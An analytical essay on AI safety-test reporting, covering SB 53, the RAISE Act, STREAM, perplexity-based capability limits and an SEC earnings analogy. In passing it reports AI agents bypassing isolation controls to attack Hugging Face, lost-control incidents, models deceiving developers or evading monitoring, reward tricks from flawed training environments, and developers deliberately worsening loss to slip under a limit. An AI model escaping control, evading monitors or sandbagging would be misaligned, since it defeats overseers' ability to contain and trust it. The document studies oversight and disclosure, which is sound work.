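The public will probably never see the summaries of internal-use assessments that AI developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public-records law and told the office to limit access to staff who need them. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on safety incidents, with the details anonymized and combined, but the report need not cover internal-use assessments.

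California does not automatically receive much either. It gets a summary of an assessment, whereas the European AI Office is supposed to get all the relevant results and some sample outputs. For a model already on sale, state officials initially get the same transparency report as everyone else and have to investigate to learn more.

Developers can remove information from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI similarly explained why it withheld the name of the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into.

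This rule helps separate legitimate secrecy from selective reporting, but it has a large gap. It covers information that a developer removes from a document, and probably not results that were never in it. If a company ran a test in ten settings and summarized only one, it would have redacted nothing, so the five-year rule would not require it to keep the other nine results. The FTC's order against Workado is stricter on this point because it requires Workado to keep any evidence that contradicts its claims.

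The state may be most likely to learn about an omitted result from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban should apply to launch posts and interviews, because it is not limited to formal reports.

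Because the law bars "misleading" statements, a developer could break it by citing an accurate score. Suppose a developer cites a low hacking score as proof that its model is safe, although it knows that the model scored far higher with better tools and more attempts. The Attorney General would have a decent case against the developer.

The developer could defend itself by showing that its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief should not excuse a careless claim. This is more forgiving than the FTC's test for deception, under which the company's intent does not matter. The exception is sensible because testing methods are unsettled, and companies that feared a penalty for every honest mistake would publish less. But since the law prescribes no test settings, a developer can often give a defensible reason for using the settings that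 produced the score it prefers.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up to more.

A developer can also face the penalty for failing to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A breach is much easier to prove if the company committed to stop at a score of 80% than if it committed to a "holistic" judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. This finding is consistent with the incentive to promise little, though companies also have scientific reasons to avoid fixed numbers.

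A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach", which supporters see as a strength. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed, so the law should first produce evidence. Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies would check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The checking is the weak part, and *Trust but Verify* itself says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

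### How OpenAI and Anthropic comply

SB 53 lets a developer use its system card as the transparency report. This avoids duplication, and it may also leave no second set of figures to compare with the card.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's safety framework in California and a public summary of its safety framework for the EU. It states that OpenAI records its risk results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with California's transparency report, and also publishes details in system cards. It is therefore unclear which document is meant to satisfy California's requirement. If the Model Report is also the California report, OpenAI has to publish it and explain any redactions, although the EU would let the company keep most of it confidential. If the system card is the California report, OpenAI can share the fuller Model Report with EU regulators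 only.

The framework, the Astra system card and the short *Safety overview* do not use the same measures. In the framework, OpenAI sorts cyber capability into three tiers, described in words. Tier 3 includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The system card gives success rates and the label "Critical", while the overview gives only the label. "Critical" comes from a separate, voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says may define catastrophic risk differently. The descriptions of "Critical" and Tier 3 are similar, but readers have to connect the two themselves.

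The framework and the system card also use different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, the framework puts a model in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The system card often compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026. Both comparisons are useful, since the first measures the total added danger and the second measures the latest increase, but a small improvement on Sol could still be a huge improvement on the 2021 tools.

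OpenAI says in the framework that it decides in advance which test scores will signal a possible new tier, but the framework does not list those scores or set a number of attempts or a computing budget. OpenAI also says it treats a single round of elicitation as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, which is the right way to read such a result. The system card gives far more detail on test settings.

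Anthropic also keeps two policies: the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is its legal document for SB 53, and the older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The compliance framework explains how Anthropic sorts models into tiers for risks such as cyberattacks and sabotage by AI, while each model's results appear in its system card. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it thinks developers should be open about how they assess and manage these risks, and it says the law will stop companies from quietly abandoning such practices. Its launch posts serve a different purpose. The one for Claude Fable 5.2 opens with achievements in physics and mathematics, and SB 53 doesn't require evidence for these.

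### Two disputes with OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

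OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Fortune also reported that OpenAI relied on proxy tests to judge autonomy, so whether the company broke the law could depend on which proxy it chose and what score it treated as autonomous. The ambiguous wording is not evidence of bad faith, but the clarification would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it before releasing the model.

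In the second dispute, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

If the two counts use the same definition, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. The definitions may differ, because "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the Hugging Face attack, which allegedly involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. The state's lawyers don't have the details to settle this either. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI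 of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents, and of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In an August report, OpenAI had acknowledged that experimental models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It said that it was tightening those controls and adding monitoring, and that the July attack had not affected its customers' data.

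California based the lawsuit on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" suggests why. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke that deception. An agent can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

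### New York's law and the federal challenge

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act much closer to SB 53.

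New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The limit for later violations is still higher than California's.

The more important difference for test results is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce rules under the act. The department could eventually tell companies how to describe a test without waiting for legislators to amend the law, though it is unknown whether it will. Developers will also have to file disclosures, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. Illinois has passed a frontier-AI law too, so companies will soon have to comply with laws in three states.

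President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Overriding them would take an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation.

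Congress had rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation. When supporters tried to add a similar provision to a defense bill, 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). By then the Federal Communications Commission had opened its own inquiry into overriding state AI laws, which California's attorney general also opposed in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

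Companies reasonably ask for one standard, since filling out several sets of forms could produce more versions of the same result. Anthropic supports a federal transparency law that would require system cards. Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow those instead.

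### The federal testing framework

The federal government opposes state regulation but has developed its own evaluation framework. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) describes it as a way to decide which frontier models companies can release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under freedom-of-information law and sued to get them.

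In September 2026 the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus found little in them beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. The tests, the passing scores and the grounds for a decision remain secret. The evaluation setting is also secret, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it sees the same results as readers of a system card.

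Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and that more openness could prevent mistakes. The group is continuing its lawsuit and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases.

Marcus does not report an official reason for the redactions, but national security is the most likely one. The government had cited it in June, when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launching them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The government has a good reason to hide test questions about weapons and a reasonable one to hide exact passing scores, since developers might tune their models to just meet them. Neither reason justifies hiding who makes the decision, what kinds of risk the tests cover or whether a company can appeal, and the government could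 publish those details without helping an attacker.

### Access and evidence

Technology leaders signed an AI accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, a day before the FTC confirmed its investigation of AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the accord "self-regulatory", so it depends mainly on the companies keeping their promises.

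Leading companies had by then committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone does not make the results useful. AISI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports this, since the institute had early access but little time and could not complete some of its tests.

Testing time matters partly because dangerous behavior can be rare. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of independent runs, an evaluator with time for only 50 runs has about a 61% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Readers told only that "independent evaluators found no problem" can't tell which of these tests was done.

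Evaluators also need to know what they are testing and be free to report it. ISED recommends that they give readers enough information to understand, trust and use a result. They can't do that if the developer hasn't told them which safeguards were on, or if a contract prevents them from publishing that information.

The July attack shows that what an outside evaluator can find depends on the kind of access they have. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had compromised other organizations' systems, but points out that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened inside the labs. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An evaluator given OpenAI's list of known incidents the day before that would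 not have found the attack on it, and would have needed the raw activity logs to find it.

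## Common reporting formats and a common yardstick

Readers of a test result need to know the test's settings, but developers currently decide which settings to describe. Standardization could help through a common format, which would make developers report the same details about whatever tests they run, or a common measure, which would make them all report the same quantity. If two companies tested their models' knowledge of virology, a common format would let readers see that one had used an easier version of the questions, while a common measure would make both use the same version.

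### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers only benchmarks and leaves out experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

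| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger and the abilities that the test concerns; which scores would establish or rule out a worrying ability; a sample question and response |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; question type and scoring method; origin and quality control of the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: the model and any changes to it, its procedure, and whether the developer compared it with other graders |
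| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test and any adjustments for them; the techniques for drawing out the model's best performance |
| Performance | Summary figures such as the mean and maximum; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | For a human baseline: who took part and how the developer recruited them, their scores and any differences from the AI's test, and how the developer drew out their best performance. Without one: the reason, and another comparison with an explanation |
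| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions about near-term performance; time allowed for interpreting the results before release; notable disagreements |

Several of these fields would answer questions raised by earlier cases. OpenAI reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one test of laboratory know-how, 63% and 90%, depending on how refusals were scored. Readers could understand the gap because OpenAI explained the scoring method. The comparison between graders matters because an AI judge's mistakes can change a reported success rate by ten points or more. If a developer states in advance which score would rule out a danger, it cannot easily change that score after seeing the result.

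The interpretation group is less familiar. A conclusion deserves less trust if staff had two days to reach it than if they had a month to debate it, and readers of a system card usually cannot tell how long staff had. Reporting disagreements among staff would also be useful, though a company may be reluctant to publish them.

McCaslin and colleagues sensibly propose that a developer may leave dangerous details out of the public document if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The public then knows that somebody outside the company has seen them.

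McCaslin and colleagues point out that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could meet every criterion for a test that is much too easy. The 28 criteria also don't include listing the tests that the developer ran and left out, so although STREAM is a good defense against unclear figures, it is a weak one against selective reporting.

### What three model reports left out

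In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), three people who helped create STREAM applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so a missing item did not breach it. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. Before finishing, they also invited the companies to object.

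No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. Normally, at most 23 can apply to one test. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 on its best-documented test, and Google never did better than 5 of 19. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 for a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for one with long answers about biological risks.

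Together, the companies did better than any of them did alone. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more companies, and eight of those were met fully. For a virology test, Google published confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but no confidence intervals. Each could improve its report by adopting the others' practices, without new scientific work.

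Nobody met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would prove a conclusion wrong. The missing elicitation details are probably the most serious gap, because readers cannot interpret a low score without them. The lack of sample questions is easier to fix. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped.

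The virology test also shows that a common format is not always enough. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have hit its ceiling.

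OpenAI was hardly concealing anything, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But even a perfectly completed form would not have let readers convert the 59% into the 44% or notice the nine-point improvement, because that required someone to run the harder test.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison needs caution because the experts answered the harder version of the test and Gemini answered the easier one.

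Three reports are too few to rank the companies, so the study is more useful for identifying what the reports need to fix. The researchers deliberately chose companies that already published a lot, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved some judgment.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on someone filling in a form. Earlier checklists added work and few evaluators adopted them, so Evaluation Cards instead uses software to collect what others have already published about a test and show what is missing.

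To decide what a complete record should contain, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers, selected from 748 candidates, and sorted 730 recommendations from them. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy. The software combines benchmark descriptions, a community database of test runs and model catalogs. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organizations, and has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

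Every score is listed with its test collection, benchmark version and metric, not only the benchmark's name. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, is listed as accuracy on a version called MATH-500, from Artificial Analysis's collection of tests. Someone with a score from a different part of MATH can then see that the two aren't comparable.

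Where developers and third parties had both reported results, Reuel and colleagues also checked whether the records in the collection included basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length. Third parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and developers 0.0%.

The zero is weak evidence that developers hide their settings on purpose. The database can import records directly from several standard testing programs, which outside testers may use more often than developers do. A developer may also have described its settings in a long system card that the software did not capture. Third parties, most of which have no model to sell, still left five of every six fields blank. Habit and the lack of a shared convention probably explain much of the gap.

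The comparison also rests on a small part of the collection. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so developers and outsiders can both have reported results for at most 1.8%. The single party can be an outsider who ran a test that the developer never tried, so the 98.2% figure is weak evidence about honesty. But it does mean that a wrong score would usually have no second score to contradict it.

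The benchmarks were also poorly documented, with the median benchmark providing only 10.7% of the details that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Benchmark makers often want other people to use their tests, so they have good reason to explain them. Missing information is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad motive.

If developers left out settings mainly where their scores were well above those of outside testers, that would be better evidence of intent to deceive. Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers on one science test found an average difference of only 0.7 points, which is some reason to expect that carelessness is more common than deceit.

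### Perplexity as a common measure

A common reporting format still lets each developer choose its tests, while a common measure would remove that choice, as GAAP does for company profits. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

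His aim went beyond clearer reporting. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to pass each limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims.

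OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Going past a limit would require evidence of adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

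Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text. The result is a base model. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks such as programming, which makes it more like the product customers buy.

To measure perplexity, a tester gives the base model a text that it has not seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

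perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI published the average before taking the exponential, which is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Its figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. The measure was meant to end confusion about scores, but within a day the figures had been described in two ways. Stanciuc calls them perplexity scores, although perplexity cannot be below 1, while KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) correctly explains that they are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms,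 as is usual, the perplexities themselves fall from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or less.

Perplexity still has advantages as a common measure. It needs no scaffold, tools, repeated attempts or judge, so it avoids most of the settings that make other scores hard to compare. It also has no obvious ceiling like the one that made o3 and o1 look equal in virology. Among models that have only been pretrained, it predicts performance on many tasks better than model size or compute does.

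California's law defines a frontier model by computing effort, but perplexity would probably be a better guide. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a review by the blogger thezvi (2026), includes a similar comment from an employee of the testing organization METR who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally. Much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

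OpenAI's disclosure also gave outsiders new data on the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the results for 13 models to estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

That change in pace matters a great deal for a limit. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

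However, nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. So a loss limit of 0.70, though precise, would only vaguely limit how dangerous a model could be.

### The same text with two perplexities

Perplexity is an average per token, and models use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat "unhappiness" as a single token, while another splits it into three. Two models that predict a text equally well can therefore get different scores if they divide it into different numbers of tokens.

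Suppose two models read the same 400-byte passage. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. Each model has a total loss of 160 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, so both gave the whole passage the same probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 160 nats | 160 nats |
| Number of tokens | 100 | 80 |
| Loss per token | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.95 | 7.39 |
| Bits per byte | 0.58 | 0.58 |

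Model B looks much worse only because its tokenizer produced fewer and longer tokens. The last row repairs this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The passage has 400 bytes whichever tokenizer is used, so the two models now get the same score. The score also indicates how much a program could compress the passage using a model's predictions. With either model, it could store the passage in about 231 bits, plus a small overhead, instead of the original 3,200.

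The problem may affect OpenAI's own series. thezvi reports a concern that the company did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer divides the same text into fewer tokens, the chart would make GPT-4o look worse than it was. That change could not explain the acceleration in 2026, though. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the chart's shape may be an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, which is text kept out of training for use in tests.

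### Which text to use

Bits per byte makes two models' scores comparable only if both are tested on the same text. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, while Anthropic used its own data and units for the loss curve it published on December 4. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The curves don't show which company has the stronger base model.

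The choice of text could easily favor one developer. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well and may be worse at predicting medical papers or conversation. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) designed a benchmark called Paloma to deal with this. It measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds of English text and code, from Reddit forums to individual programming languages, because a score on one kind may not carry over to the rest. A shared AI limit would need something similar, plus a rule for how much each kind of text counts toward the combined result.

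Loss on a company's own code could also overstate progress if the company's earlier AI models wrote some of that code, because its later models might predict it unusually easily.

If the test text were public, anyone could repeat the measurement, but the text would soon end up in training data. A secret text would need a custodian that all the developers trusted, and OpenAI's privileged access to FrontierMath is a reason not to give a competitor that role. The custodian would also need access to the base models, which companies rarely offer to outsiders. A government institute could probably do the job if it had that access.

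### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to the proposal OpenAI made in the article that contained the loss curve. He thanked Pachocki for publishing the data and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he objected to basing a limit on it unless other measures made up for three drawbacks.

The most important is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using a general capability score that Anthropic calculates internally. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the figures:

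| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between those of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI's own chart, as thezvi observes, shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the two models are almost three years apart. A regulator who had watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress in that period.

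Anthropic's capability score is an internal figure from a competitor, so outsiders cannot verify the exact numbers. But the argument depends only on the models' order being right, and few people who have used o3 and GPT-4o for hard problems would dispute how the score ranks those two.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could cheat. A company close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas the usual worry about AI scores is that companies will make their models look better, as with the leaderboard version of Llama 4. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks changes in training could worsen the loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. For instance, if the test text were code with programmers' comments, a developer might strip the comments from its training data. The model would then predict comments badly but could still write good programs.

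Testing on hundreds of kinds of secret text would make this harder. It would not address Kaplan's remaining objection that, if a limit applied only to pretraining, honest companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of unintended behavior may be greater. In this stage, a model learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks the developer did not foresee. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it trains models, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

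These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements". The two scientists agree more than some coverage suggests. Faisal summarizes Kaplan as saying the brake would not work, but Kaplan wrote that a complete system would need to deal with the drawbacks and that he was eager to work on shared measures. Kaplan disagrees with OpenAI mainly about how much to rely on a single number.

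Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. These measures are closer to regulators' concerns but much harder to standardize. An overall capability score depends on which benchmarks it includes and how much computing the tester allows. A model's measured ability to evade monitoring depends on the monitor and on how hard the testers try to elicit evasion. Two companies could therefore use the same name for quite different measurements.

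Perplexity would help customers even less than regulators. Customers buy a model after reinforcement learning, with safeguards and tools attached, and GPT-4o and o3 were very different products despite having nearly the same loss. A hospital choosing software to summarize patients' records would still need error rates for records like its own, and would need to know how errors were defined. For results like these, and for most of Kaplan's additional measures, a common number would be of little use without a common format showing how each company produced it.

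## How US regulators dealt with companies' own profit figures

Company accounting has both a common measure of profit, defined by generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and a required format, called a reconciliation, for showing how a company's own profit figure differs from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, took about 30 years to arrive at this system.

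### Pro forma earnings and the 2001 warning

The SEC objected to companies' own profit figures as early as 1973. It argued that even if GAAP profit was a poor guide to some companies' performance, a company should not decide for itself which measure was best and "present that figure to its shareholders as Truth".

In the late 1990s many companies published profit figures that did not follow standard accounting rules. They called these pro forma earnings, and usually published them in a press release days or weeks before the formal report with the full accounts. About 1,500 companies used such figures in press releases in 2001, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Feds proposing new rules on pro forma reporting*.

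A company can have good reasons to leave a cost out of its profit figure. If it closes a factory, the cost may hide an excellent year at its other factories, and an investor trying to predict next year's profit would want to know about both. But no rule defined "pro forma", so one company could leave out the cost of a merger while its competitor also left out advertising.

The SEC responded in December 2001 with a formal warning, printed in the Federal Register (2001). The SEC accepted that pro forma figures could be useful, but reminded companies that the laws against fraud applied to such figures. A literally true statement could still mislead investors if it omitted something important, for example by turning a loss into a profit without clearly explaining what was missing. The SEC added that departures from GAAP would generally not by themselves make a figure misleading if the company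 explained each one in plain English and gave its amount in the same statement.

The law firm WilmerHale called this a "yellow light" in its *Corporate Advisor*, because the SEC had been less tolerant before. Many companies felt comfortable using their own profit figures cautiously.

### The Trump Hotels case

Six weeks after the warning, the SEC settled a case about pro forma reporting, which CNN/Money's *SEC cites Trump Hotels* (2002) described as the agency's first. Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, chaired by Donald Trump, had issued a press release reporting a profit of $0.63 per share for the third quarter of 1999, above the $0.54 that analysts expected.

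The company said that this figure left out an $81.4 million charge for closing the Trump World's Fair casino, but did not mention that it included a one-time gain of $17.2 million. The gain came when a restaurant, the All Star Café, gave up its lease at another of the company's casinos and left its fittings behind. The company correctly recorded the value of the fittings as income. The SEC's *In the Matter of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc* (2002) gives the figures with and without these items.

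| Third quarter | Net income | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $5.3 million | $0.24 |
| 1999, charge left out and gain left in (as promoted) | $14.0 million | $0.63 |
| 1999, charge and gain both left out | $3.0 million | $0.14 |
| 1999, charge and gain both left in (GAAP) | −$67.4 million | −$3.04 |

The company beat the forecast only by excluding the one-time charge from its profit figure and keeping the one-time gain. It would have missed if it had included both or excluded both.

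The GAAP loss appeared in the financial data attached to the release, but the gain was much harder to find. Earlier releases had split revenue into casino, rooms, food and "other", and a jump in "other" would have prompted questions. For this quarter the company switched to a single revenue line for each casino. Its chief executive also credited the results to better margins, lower marketing costs and higher sales outside the casinos. The SEC accepted that these statements were "nominally true", but without the gain the improvements were negligible.

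Some analysts learned about the gain before other investors did. Analysts began telephoning with questions, and within hours the chief financial officer had explained the gain to several of them. The shares rose 7.8% that day. Three days later, Deutsche Bank analysts and a local newspaper reported the effect of the gain, and the shares fell about 6%. The company disclosed the gain in a footnote to its quarterly report a week after that.

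To prove this kind of fraud, the SEC must show that a company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The FTC has less to prove when it challenges an advertisement. The SEC concluded that Trump Hotels had acted knowingly or recklessly. The company had announced that its profit figure excluded one unusual item, which implied that the figure included no other large unusual items.

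The company settled without admitting or denying the findings and promised not to break the law again. It paid no fine, according to Fortune (2016). The SEC considered the company's quick corrections and how briefly the violation lasted, but the penalty was still mild for a misleading announcement that moved the share price.

### Regulation G and Item 10(e)

The Trump Hotels case showed that the SEC could use existing fraud law against a misleading pro forma figure, but only after investigating what the company knew. Congress wanted a duty that applied whenever a company published such a figure. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the SEC to write rules making companies reconcile pro forma figures with GAAP. The SEC adopted those rules in 2003.

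The rules replaced the loose term "pro forma" with "non-GAAP financial measure". The new term covers figures for past or future financial performance, financial position or cash flows, but not operating statistics such as the number of customers or stores.

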